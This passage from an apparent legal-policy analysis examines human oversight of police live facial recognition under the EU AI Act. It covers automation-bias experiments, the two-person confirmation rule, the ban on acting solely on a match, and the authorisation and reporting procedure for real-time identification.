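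The experimenters made only one pair in ten a mismatch, because impostors are rare at a passport desk. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed nearly half of the mismatches at that rate, compared with a quarter when half of the pairs were mismatches. A live police camera may instead produce more false matches than true ones. Operators who have dismissed twenty false matches in a row may well expect another and overlook a true one, though the passport experiments do not test this.

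*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) reports that participants who trusted automation more gained more from a face-matching aid. The average participant still did worse than the aid alone, but a skilled minority outperformed it.

### Influences other than the computer

Operators can also be misled by information that does not come from the system. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 lay participants a surveillance camera picture of a robber and three faces that a search had supposedly found. All three were lookalikes whom the researchers presumed innocent. In one task, each face had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, but they did not pick it as the robber more often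 than the other two. In total, 110 participants picked one of the three men, and 37 answered that none was the robber.

In the other task, the researchers randomly assigned a biographical detail to each face. Participants most often misidentified the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before. Article 14(4)(b) covers only reliance on the system's output, so a provider could fully comply without addressing this influence. A watch list entry that displays previous convictions next to the photograph could create the same problem. The finding supports Laux and Ruschemeier's argument that the Act should have addressed all cognitive biases in oversight.

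A colleague's opinion can have a similar effect. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of faces and told some of them about an earlier decision. The decision influenced their ratings equally whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, people leaned towards the decision of a fictional "super-recogniser", someone with an exceptional memory for faces, and those who were better at recognising faces were no less affected.

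### The Commission's experiment on discrimination

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

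The researchers warned the last group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as much as the others followed the fair AI's. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour female applicants. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The warning did not prevent this discrimination, but the experiment does not show how participants would have behaved without it, because everyone with the generic AI received it.

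Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe the main pattern as algorithm aversion. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. Oversight therefore failed in two ways, because the professionals adopted some of the AI's discrimination and added some of their own.

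An operator at a police camera would have even less chance of noticing discrimination. If a system wrongly matches members of one ethnic group more often, the operator still sees one match at a time, and the pattern shows up only when someone counts the errors by group. In follow-up interviews, the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They also put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

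### Warnings, training, explanations and delay

Telling people about automation bias does little by itself. Hua and colleagues describe an early experiment in which participants followed on-screen labels even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Green cites a review which found that automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports inconsistent benefits from training and from displaying confidence scores.

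Training in comparing faces is more promising than training about bias. Edakoth and colleagues point to research in which inexperienced people became more accurate after learning to focus on particular facial features, and they expect trained examiners to catch more false matches than their volunteers did. A police force would probably gain more by selecting and training people who are good at the task than by teaching everyone about automation bias. However, good face recognisers still followed the fictional super-recogniser, so skill does not fully prevent the bias.

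*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Face matching does not seem to meet that condition, because an operator checks a match by comparing the two faces, which is the task itself. An explanation of how the network reached its score would give the operator more to read without making the comparison easier.

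Designers can also make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation, for example by hiding it until they have committed to their own answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, such "cognitive forcing" reduces automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions failed in an experiment on psychiatric judgements of violence risk with 373 participants, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. The design that prompted them to examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, but participants found a different design more helpful, so a manufacturer that chose by customer satisfaction could pick a weaker safeguard.

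Hua and colleagues' experiment suggests that answering before seeing the system's answer offers limited protection in face matching. Their participants also had to do this, yet they still switched to many of the system's errors. Extra time helped only a little, with final accuracy of 77.6% when participants saw the faces for two seconds and 79.8% when they saw them for ten. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy by 44% at two seconds and by 31% at ten, but with only two system errors at each speed the difference was not statistically significant. The faces also disappeared before participants answered, so the experiment cannot show how accurate people would be with a minute to compare both images on the screen.

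### Does mandatory oversight give false assurance?

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that these policies can do harm. Citing evidence that people cannot reliably correct algorithms, he argues that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems seem safe to legislators and the public, who then accept systems they would otherwise have rejected. He also argues that if an algorithm is too unreliable to use without frequent human corrections, the government should improve it or stop using it.

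One of Green's examples closely resembles the awareness duty. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's prediction of reoffending in sentencing, provided that the prediction came with a list of known concerns about the tool and the judges kept their discretion. Green objects that the court gave judges contradictory guidance by telling them both to value the tool's accuracy and to distrust it, and that judges often use their discretion in harsher and racially biased ways.

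He also argues that oversight rules shift blame to the person with the least power. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false face match, the technology companies blamed the officers who had used the system. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, since they chose to deploy the system. In his view, only a ban on police face recognition could remedy such harms.

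The newer face-matching results weaken but do not refute the first step of this argument. Untrained reviewers who did not know the computer's answer caught about four in five false matches even at the strictest setting, which meaningfully reduces wrongful stops. Operators who do see the answer will probably catch fewer. A human check can still give false assurance if a judge or a parliament assumes that it catches nearly everything.

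Better design is one reply, and Green himself expects research to bring some improvement. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty becomes stricter as knowledge improves. A manufacturer would then find it harder to rely on a warning that research had shown to be ineffective. But a standard cannot require a remedy that nobody has found. For face matching, the evidence so far is clearer for showing operators a score instead of only a label than for any method of forcing them to think.

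Green proposes making institutions responsible. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the Joint Research Centre study, likewise recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that monitors outcomes. The AI Act adopts part of this approach for live police use, which needs a national law and a fundamental rights impact assessment, but neither requires proof that operators can recognise a false match.

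The most direct response is to test the overseers. Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief that human overseers should be used only where they are proven to be effective at preventing harm in the given case, and an article in The Parliament Magazine called for mandatory tests while the Act was still a proposal. The Spanish regulator's forced-error exercise could serve as such a test for police. To be realistic, it would have to use pairs that the force's own system has wrongly matched at the threshold the force uses, since Edakoth and colleagues found that difficulty depends on both the system and the threshold. It would also need true matches, or an operator could pass by rejecting every pair.

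A short test would not be enough. An operator who accepts one in five false matches in the long run would accept two or fewer out of 20 about 21% of the time, and so appear to have at most half their true error rate. With 100 false matches, the chance of this falls below 1%. The longer test would take a few hours per operator, which is little work for a force that already runs live face recognition, but the Act does not require it.

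## Confirmation by two people and the rule against acting on a match alone

Even an operator who passes a demanding test will confirm some false matches, so the AI Act requires a second person for remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, oversight measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

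The phrase "action or decision" is broad. Sending a patrol to find someone in the crowd because the system matched their face is already an action, even if the patrol never speaks to them. An officer sent to compare a picture on a phone with the person in front of them can hardly be the second checker, because the force acted on the match by sending that officer.

As with other oversight measures, the manufacturer can build this check into the software or leave it to the police. Recital 73 allows the two people to come from different organisations, lets the operator be one of them, and suggests that automatically logging their separate verifications may be enough. However, a log showing that two accounts confirmed a match does not prove that two people compared the faces. Two confirmations a second apart would be suspicious.

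### Why the two must check separately

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, both confirm 10% of 10%, so 1% of false matches pass. If the second checker repeats the first one's error 60% of the time, 6% pass. In general,

share of false matches that pass = p × q,

where p is the chance that the first checker confirms a false match, and q is the chance that the second confirms a false match the first has already confirmed.

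Errors can coincide even if the checkers never speak to each other, because some pairs of faces are hard for anyone to tell apart. Suppose one false match in five involves a close lookalike, and each checker wrongly confirms 30% of those and 5% of the rest. Each checker then wrongly confirms 10% of false matches overall, but both wrongly confirm 2%, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

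| Hypothetical arrangement | False matches that pass, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One checker | 100 |
| Two checkers with unrelated errors | 10 |
| Two checkers who never confer, with some close lookalikes | 20 |
| Second checker repeats the first one's error 60% of the time | 60 |

The Act does not define "separately". It could mean only that each person must record their own verdict or, more strictly, that neither may know the other's verdict before deciding. Recital 73 gives some support to the narrower reading, since it warns against unnecessary burden and delay. The purpose of the rule supports the stricter reading, because most of the benefit is lost if the second checker follows the first, as the experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests people tend to do.

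If the second checker receives only matches that the first has confirmed, they can infer the first verdict even when the screen hides it. A police force could avoid this by sending every match to both people at once, which doubles the work, or by also sending the second checker some matches that the first dismissed. The two checkers would usually still see the same alert from the same system, so automation bias could push them towards the same mistake, and Article 14(5) does not prevent this.

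Requiring a second confirmation also rules out some correct matches. If two people check independently and each recognises the wanted person 90% of the time, both will do so 81% of the time. The untrained volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues recognised 67% of true pairs, so two such people checking independently would both confirm 45%.

### The exception for police, border and asylum authorities

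The second subparagraph of Article 14(5) lifts the two-person requirement for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. A private company that lawfully runs such a system for its own purposes cannot use the exception. A state could therefore let its police, who can arrest people, rely on one checker while a stadium operator must have two.

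The obvious argument for the exception is staffing. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time employees, and adding a second checker would take five more. But the two people may work for different organisations, so one central team could provide the second check for many sites. The case for an exception is stronger where a match needs a response within seconds, or where missing a correct match could cost a life.

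The wording of the exception seems to require a legislative decision, so a police chief who is short of staff could not invoke it alone. Article 14(5) does not oblige Member States to report that they use the exception, and no official list is required. Recent Swedish and German legislation gives some indication of how states are treating it.

Sweden has legislated for live facial recognition by police, apparently without the exception to the two-person check. None of the 18 sections of the draft law in the Swedish Government's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025) lifts that check. The law was to take effect on 1 July 2026, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. Because the AI Act applies directly, Swedish police will need two people to confirm a match once Article 14 covers their system, unless another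 law provides otherwise.

A German Government bill of May 2026, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), would let investigators search the internet automatically for faces and other biometric data from a criminal case. Its explanatory memorandum states that the AI Act's two-person requirement does not apply if it would cause disproportionate effort, but leaves out the Act's condition that a law must consider the requirement disproportionate. An investigator who relied on this summary could conclude that a busy unit may exempt itself. The memorandum does not change the Act, and the bill's own provisions on these searches contain no exception.

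The memorandum also requires investigators to check that the facial features correspond and that the picture found online is genuine and not generated by AI before a hit can lead to further measures. The check for AI-generated pictures is a useful addition because two people who compare faces carefully may both confirm a convincing fake. The text does not specify how many investigators must make these checks.

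### Decisions based "solely" on a match

A separate rule limits what police may do with a match. Article 5(3) prohibits decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person if they are based solely on the output of a real-time system. Article 26(10) sets the same limit for police searches of recorded material. Only the rule for live use applies so far. Because the rule has no exception, a Member State that lifts the two-person check still cannot let its police arrest someone based solely on a match.

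The European Commission gives the example of police arresting and imprisoning someone for a serious crime on the basis of a face match, without further checks. Such checks could show whether the person was somewhere else at the time or could not be the suspect for another reason. The Commission adds that the rule against acting on a match alone applies in addition to human oversight under Article 14.

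It is less clear whether a decision is still based "solely" on the system's output once two people have confirmed that the faces match. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats the two-person check as the specific form of the further checks. The Act's wording gives this some support, since a human comparison is a judgement that the system did not make.

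The Commission's examples suggest otherwise, because an alibi is evidence from outside the two images. Such evidence is also useful for a statistical reason. The system selected the pair because the faces look alike, so a person who agrees that they do adds less support for the match than it seems.

At the hypothetical festival, the system produces on average 0.9 correct matches and 5 false ones. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers recognised 67% of true pairs and wrongly accepted 21% of false matches at the strictest setting. Two checkers who performed like them and worked independently would both confirm 0.9 × 0.67² ≈ 0.40 correct matches and 5 × 0.21² ≈ 0.22 false ones. About 35% of the confirmed matches would therefore still be wrong. Trained checkers should do better, but these figures hardly justify an arrest without other evidence.

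### Stops, searches and arrests

The Act does not define "adverse legal effect". An arrest has one, because it takes away a person's liberty. A compulsory search very probably does too. A stop is harder to classify, and its status may depend on whether the person is legally obliged to stay.

| Police step after a match | Two-person check | "Solely" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Following the person covertly | Applies | Probably does not apply |
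| Asking questions the person may refuse to answer | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| A stop the person must obey | Applies | Probably applies |
| A compulsory search | Applies | Very probably applies |
| An arrest | Applies | Applies |

Formal steps on paper may also count as acting on a match. Under Finnish law, a person becomes a suspect only when police open a criminal investigation, according to the Finnish Government's draft bill on searches of recorded material, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle hallituksen esitykseksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi* (2026). If police opened an investigation against a named person because of a match alone, they would change that person's legal status before any officer had met them.

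In live identification, police often have to stop a person to find out whether the match is right, because they cannot ask for an identity document before then. If a stop counts as an adverse decision, they need more than the match to justify it beforehand, such as a careful comparison of the images, a matching height or tattoo, or information that the wanted person planned to be there. After the stop, documents or fingerprints can support or rule out an arrest.

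### What the SCHUFA judgment adds

Police could formally comply with the rule by having an officer approve every match. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its business partners made the decisions.

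Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A German court referred a case about credit scoring to the CJEU, stating that a bank would refuse a loan in almost all cases if the applicant's score was insufficient. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise the agency that produced the score could avoid Article 22 by calling it preparatory, and the customer could not get an explanation from the lender, which generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

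By analogy, a match could itself be the decision if patrols stop almost everyone the system reports, even though an officer formally orders each stop. The analogy is strongest where one body identifies people and another acts on the match. If a central unit sends a patrol only a name and the word "confirmed", the patrol cannot judge the match. The German bill's memorandum also considers having foreign, possibly private, providers carry out searches, so investigators might know as little about a hit as the bank knew about the score.

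The SCHUFA judgment does not settle the matter for police, because it interprets the General Data Protection Regulation and police follow the Law Enforcement Directive. The CJEU also did not need to find a legal effect, because it was enough that the score significantly affected the woman. Articles 5(3) and 26(10) of the AI Act mention only adverse legal effects, so covert surveillance could fall outside them even if a court adopted SCHUFA's broad view of what counts as a decision. Article 11 of the Directive fills part of this gap, since it also covers automated decisions that significantly affect a person. But it lets national law authorise such decisions with safeguards, which the AI Act's "solely" rule does not.

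### When a human check is real

An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the SCHUFA ruling relied on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. For police, the equivalent evidence would be how officers treat matches in practice, which depends partly on their working conditions. The European Commission cites guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. The guidance warns that time pressure, burdensome procedures and possible harm to their careers can lead officers to accept results uncritically.

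The share of matches that officers confirm is useful evidence only if one also knows how many matches were correct. Suppose that careful checkers confirm 90% of correct matches and 10% of false ones. In the festival crowd, where 15 matches in 100 are correct, they will confirm about 22, so a team that approves nearly everything stands out. At the festival's single entrance, where 95 in 100 are correct, careful checkers will confirm about 86, which is much closer to the 100 confirmed by a team that approves every match. A court that looked only at whether officers confirm almost every match could therefore mistake careful checkers with an accurate system for officers who approve matches without checking them.

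To tell the two apart, a supervisor needs to know how checkers respond to matches that are known to be false, which the Spanish regulator's forced-error exercise measures. A team's verdicts on 100 false pairs would show this far better than the share of matches it confirms at the entrance. For a two-person check, the exercise should also record whether the second checker makes the same mistakes as the first, because the force needs that result to find its own value for q.

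## How police obtain and report an authorisation for real-time identification

Police need authorisation to run a real-time biometric identification system. Article 5 of the AI Act sets the conditions for that authorisation and specifies what they must report afterwards.

In a hypothetical case, a man abducts a nine-year-old girl outside her school at 15:00 on a Friday. A witness recognises him as a former neighbour, and his bank tells the police that he has just bought two tickets for a 17:30 train. The police want to run live face recognition at the city's main station from 16:00 until midnight, in case he takes a later train. Their watch list contains only the girl and the man.

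The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 discuss several similar cases. The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an entry on the Italian legal site BioDiritto.

### A national law and a permitted objective

Police need a national law that allows real-time identification, because Article 5 does not itself give them a legal basis for it. Without such a law, police use has been illegal since 2 February 2025, however strong the evidence. Under Article 5(5), each Member State decides whether to allow it, fully or in part. A law that allows it must specify the objectives and offences it covers and set detailed rules for requesting, issuing, using and supervising authorisations. The law may be stricter than the Act but not more permissive.

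The state must notify the European Commission of these rules within 30 days of adopting them. The Commission confirms receipt, but this does not mean the law is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission also warns, by analogy with the CJEU's 2019 Airbnb judgment, that a law may be unenforceable in court if the state misses the deadline.

The search must be strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

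- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence in Annex II, if that offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the Member State

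Annex II has 16 entries, including murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. The four-year threshold applies to the maximum sentence the law allows, not the sentence the suspect is likely to receive. A small drug deal could therefore meet it, and the judge would have to rely on proportionality to refuse.

The girl is a victim of abduction. The man is a suspect, and the police can search for him because kidnapping is in Annex II. If national law allowed only searches for victims, the police probably could not put his photograph on the list, even though finding him might be the quickest way to find her.

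The legal basis can also depend on how a country classifies a search. In some Member States, searching for a vulnerable missing adult is an administrative matter with no link to crime. The European Commission considers such a search outside Article 5, so the General Data Protection Regulation governs it and the police do not need an authorisation under the AI Act. The same use of cameras might therefore need a judge's approval in one country but not in another.

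### Whom the system may look for

Article 5(2) allows live identification "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The European Commission interprets this as a safeguard against indiscriminate surveillance. Police may start a search only for specific people whom they have reason to believe are victims or are involved in the threat or crime, and "confirming" includes finding out where they are. Police need not know the person's name. If they learn that a terrorist group will attack at a certain time and place, they may search for its members without knowing which of them will carry out the attack, provided they have the members' biometric data.

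The Commission gives an example of a prohibited use in which police park a camera van at a stadium for a football match. Their watch list contains suspected burglars and fraudsters, people of interest to the intelligence services, and vulnerable people with mental health problems. Live identification might be lawful for some of them, but the list is not specific enough and nothing links the people on it to the match.

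In another of the Commission's examples, police investigating several burglaries make a composite picture of the suspect from witness descriptions, take photographs of similar-looking people from a custody database, and search for them live. The Commission rejects this search because burglary is not in Annex II, and does not discuss the list of photographs itself. Even if the crime were murder, the search would seem hard to reconcile with the requirement of a "specifically targeted individual". Police might argue that it targeted one suspect, but at most one person on the list could be that suspect, and the system would track the others because they look like him. A correct match would therefore usually lead officers to an innocent person. A judge would notice the problem only after learning how the police compiled the list.

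### The impact assessment and the register

The police must do some of the paperwork before an abduction happens. Under Article 5(2), the authority may approve the use of a system only if the force has completed a fundamental rights impact assessment and registered the system in an EU database. In an emergency, the police may start using the system first, provided they register it without undue delay. The Commission suggests that registration within 24 hours might be reasonable after a live shooting. Article 5(2) makes no such exception for the assessment, so a force that has never assessed its system cannot lawfully use it to find an abducted girl.

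According to the Commission, the assessment should name the police force, its legal basis and the technology, and describe the reference database and the sources of its pictures. It should state how long and how often the force expects to use the system, and consider the effects on the person sought, the other people in the database and passers-by. It should also consider less intrusive alternatives and explain how anyone the system misidentifies can complain.

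The Commission wants the force to write this assessment at an abstract level before it first uses the system, and to put the facts of each case in the request for authorisation. Under Article 27(2), the force can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases but must update it when something changes. The assessment might therefore be two years old when the girl disappears, and it would contain nothing about her, the station or that day's watch list. Since the July 2026 amendments, it may refer to the force's separate data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it. A judge who did not receive that second document might find only a cross-reference instead of the details.

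The register is even less useful to a judge, since it records that the force uses the system but not each search. Article 49(4) limits the force's entry to contact details for the force and the person who submitted the entry, and a link to the manufacturer's entry. The force's entry omits the impact assessment summary that other public bodies must supply, and the manufacturer does not upload its instructions for use. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise police AI can access this part of the database.

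### Whether these conditions already apply

Police must already complete the assessment required by Article 5(2), as the Commission also concluded. A police force might argue that the assessment is not due until December 2027, because Article 5(2) requires it "as provided for in Article 27" and that article does not apply until then. This argument is weak. The legislators postponed Article 27 without changing the condition in Article 5(2), and a provision can refer to an article for its content even if that article does not yet apply by itself.

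The delay probably suspends the duty in Article 27(3) to send the assessment's results to the market surveillance authority, because Article 5(2) requires only that the force complete the assessment. Until December 2027, a force could keep the assessment private unless national law, a supervisor or the judge required disclosure.

Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 49, on registration, is in Section 5 and has applied since 2 August 2026. Police may not yet be bound by it, because Article 49 covers "high-risk" systems and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1. But Article 5(2) makes registration a condition in its own right, so the safer reading is that police must register now. They may find this difficult, because a force registers its use by selecting the manufacturer's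 entry, and the manufacturer of an older system may have no duty to create one before 2030.

The Commission's AI Office must develop a template questionnaire for the assessment. It had apparently not published one by summer 2026. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a vendor's document written after the legislators had agreed on the delay, describes the official template as still in development. The Commission intended its 2025 list of contents for use only until the template appeared.

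FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, has called for clear and consistent guidance on these assessments. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have published their own guide, which police forces do not have to follow. It aims to make the assessments more than a formality, according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*.

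### The request and its limits

Police need a new "express and specific" authorisation for each use, according to Recital 35 of the AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a main railway station. Police may install face-recognition cameras there without an authorisation under the Act, but they need one to identify a terrorist live when they have concrete indications that he will arrive by train. A standing permission for the station would not be enough. The requirement still applies if the railway company runs the cameras on the instructions of the police.

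The police must give reasons for their request and send it to a court or an independent administrative authority in the Member State where they will use the system. That body's decision must be binding. If the person they are looking for crosses a border by train, police at the next station need a law that allows such use and an authorisation, both from their own country.

Under Article 5(3), the police must convince the authority, with "objective evidence or clear indications", that the search is necessary and proportionate. The Act defines neither term, but the word "or" suggests that clear indications can be weaker than objective evidence. The ticket purchase is objective evidence that the man planned to travel. The witness's recognition of him is at least a clear indication of who he is. A general belief that abductors often take trains would not meet either standard.

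The authority must also weigh the harm that might occur without the system against the consequences of using it for everyone concerned, considering how serious, probable and widespread each would be. The Commission adds that the police should consider less intrusive means. For example, two officers with photographs might be enough if every passenger for the 17:30 train had to pass through one gate.

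Real-time identification must be limited to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people concerned. The Commission rules out indefinite periods, though police may ask for an extension. The area should normally be smaller than a whole city, but it can include several places if the evidence points to them. In the Commission's example of a terrorist attack on a Christmas market, police may use real-time identification at the nearby station and at the destinations of trains that left shortly after the attack.

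These limits also affect how many innocent people the system will match. Suppose 40,000 people pass the cameras in an evening and one in a million comparisons between different people produces a false match.

| Hypothetical scope of the authorisation | Faces scanned | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| One station, one evening, two people on the list | 40,000 | 0.08 |
| One station, seven evenings, two people | 280,000 | 0.56 |
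| Ten stations, seven evenings, two people | 2.8 million | 5.6 |
| Ten stations, seven evenings, 500 people | 2.8 million | 1,400 |

The narrow search would produce a false match about once in twelve such evenings, and the widest would produce 1,400 in a week. To estimate the number of false matches, a judge needs the false match rate, the length of the list and the expected size of the crowd.

### What the authorising body must see

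The Act does not list the documents that police must attach to a request. The Commission's guidelines contain such a list, but only as examples of what national law "may regulate".

| Information | Does the AI Act require police to give it to the authority? | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for the search, with place and period | Yes | Police should provide sufficient evidence |
| Error rates | Not expressly | National law may require them |
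| Match threshold | Not expressly | National law may require it |
| Make-up of the watch list | Not expressly, but the authority must limit the people concerned | National law may require a specification of the database |
| Impact assessment | Not expressly, but police must have completed it | The authority should base its decision on it |

In the last row, the Commission comes closest to requiring technical information. It says the authority should base its review of necessity and proportionality on the impact assessment, which a judge can hardly do without reading it. The assessment should describe the system's accuracy, so the judge would learn something about error rates. But this advice is not binding, and a general assessment need not give the threshold or the watch list for a particular deployment.

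The accuracy figures that manufacturers must supply under Article 13 from December 2027 will not close this gap. Manufacturers must give them to the police, as deployer, but not to the judge, and Article 5 does not require the police to pass them on. Article 13 also does not expressly require disclosure of the threshold chosen for a particular search, which the police may have set themselves.

There is a good argument that the Act indirectly requires error rates. The authority must take account of the probability of harm to everyone affected, such as officers stopping the wrong child. Nobody can estimate that probability without a false match rate. The necessity test supports the same conclusion, since a system that often fails to recognise children would do little to find the girl.

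A police lawyer could reply that Article 5(3) lets the authority decide what satisfies it, and that a general assurance of accuracy may be enough. The lawyer could add that the legislators listed technical details in Article 13 and chose not to do so in Article 5(3). Until the CJEU decides the question, a judge has a sound basis in the Act for asking for accuracy figures, but probably breaks no express rule by approving an application without them.

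Under Article 5(5), a member state that allows live identification must lay down detailed rules for requesting authorisation. The Commission says these rules should give the authority relevant and complete information. Its examples include a hearing in addition to the written procedure, a time limit for the decision, and a power for the authority to audit the technical details before or after the system is used.

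For the station, the police could set out on one page the two people on the list, the dates of their photographs, the threshold, the false match rate for children at that threshold, the expected crowd, and who will check the matches. This would take little time if the force had worked out the general figures in advance.

### Approving the search and checking a match

The judge normally decides before the system has compared any faces, so the judge can limit how many mistakes the system is likely to make but cannot correct them. Officers who treat approval of the search as evidence that a particular match is right have misunderstood what the judge approved.

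Article 5 does not require the police to tell the judge what happened after a search was authorised. A judge might approve ten searches after reading that false matches would be rare, and never learn that officers had stopped a dozen children who were wrongly matched. The police could then repeat the same assurance in their next request.

From December 2027, Article 12(3) will require remote identification systems to be able to record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the images that led to a match and the people who verified the results. A judge with the power under national law to see these logs could use them to check whether the police kept to the authorised hours and watch list. The required minimum does not include the match threshold or the number of faces scanned, so the logs might not show that an operator had lowered the threshold during the operation.

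### Starting before the judge has decided

Suppose the police are ready at 16:40 but cannot reach the duty judge until 18:00, half an hour after the train leaves. Article 5(3) lets them start without an authorisation in a duly justified situation of urgency. Recital 35 limits this to cases where the need for the system makes it "effectively and objectively impossible" to obtain an authorisation first. Police in a country with a judge on call at all hours would therefore rarely be able to use this route.

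The police must limit an urgent use to the absolute minimum necessary. National law sets the safeguards, and the police specify how those safeguards apply in each case. Here the police might search only at the entrances to two platforms until the 17:30 train has left, then decide whether they still have grounds to continue.

Police must request the authorisation without undue delay and within 24 hours, and explain why they could not do so earlier. The Commission counts from the moment the cameras are on and the system makes its first comparison. In this case, the 24-hour limit ends at 16:40 on Saturday, but since the judge is available at 18:00 on Friday, a request on Saturday afternoon would almost certainly be too late. The Commission wants police to give the authority the logs to prove when they started.

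The 24-hour limit applies only to the request, and Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's decision. A search could therefore continue for days while the request is pending, unless national law sets a deadline or the police no longer have grounds to search. If the police find the girl at 17:10 and switch the system off at once, they must still make the request, because the Act does not exempt a use that has already ended.

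By 18:00, a judge considering an urgent request may already know that the system found the girl, or that it led officers to stop an innocent father and daughter. Either result could influence the judge's view of whether the police had good grounds at 16:40. The judge could assess those grounds more easily if the request separated what the police knew at the start from what happened later.

### Deletion after a refusal

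If the judge refuses an urgent request, the police must stop the identification at once and delete all data, results and outputs from it. The Commission interprets this to include captured images, face templates, metadata and comparison results. Police must also delete the watch list if they built it only for this search, but may keep a database that they lawfully maintain for other purposes.

Recital 35 exempts input lawfully acquired under another law from the deletion required when an authorisation is refused. If a railway company was already recording its platforms for its own security, those recordings could be kept. The police might then ask to search them retrospectively, under different rules.

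Deletion protects the thousands of passers-by whose faces the system scanned, but it could harm the father and daughter, because the match and the two images would be the best evidence for their complaint. If the police challenge the refusal, the Commission would let a trustee hold the data, normally out of the police's reach, until there is a final decision. It does not propose the same for someone who complains about a wrongful stop, although a trustee could hold the data in that case too.

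Article 5 has no comparable deletion rule for a use that the judge approves. The Commission lists the retention period among the matters that national law may regulate, and data protection law also limits how long police may keep the data. Article 5 also does not settle whether a court may use evidence from an urgent search that a judge later refused to authorise.

### Notifications and annual reports

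Under Article 5(4), police must notify the market surveillance authority and the national data protection authority of each use of real-time identification, leaving out sensitive operational data. According to Recital 36, this lets the authorities carry out their tasks. In some countries one body may do both jobs, because the Act allows Member States to designate the data protection authority as the market surveillance authority for police AI.

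The notification must contain at least the information required for the annual reports. Article 5(6) specifies only the number of decisions on authorisation requests and their result, which for the station could be one request and one approval. The Act does not expressly require the police to report how many faces the system scanned, how many matches it produced or how many of those were wrong. The supervisors could therefore learn that a judge had approved the search but not whether it led officers to stop the wrong people.

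The two national authorities report to the Commission each year, separately or together, using a template that the Commission promised in 2025 to provide "in due time". Article 5(7) then requires the Commission to publish its own annual report with aggregated data and no sensitive operational data. The Commission thinks this could mean leaving out locations and the cameras used.

The figures may also omit some refusals. Police must notify the authorities of each use, but if a judge refuses a request before the system starts, there is no use to report. These refusals could go uncounted unless national law requires the courts or the police to report them separately. A report of 40 requests and 40 approvals might mean that the police made only well-founded requests, that judges approved every request they received, or that nobody counted the refusals.

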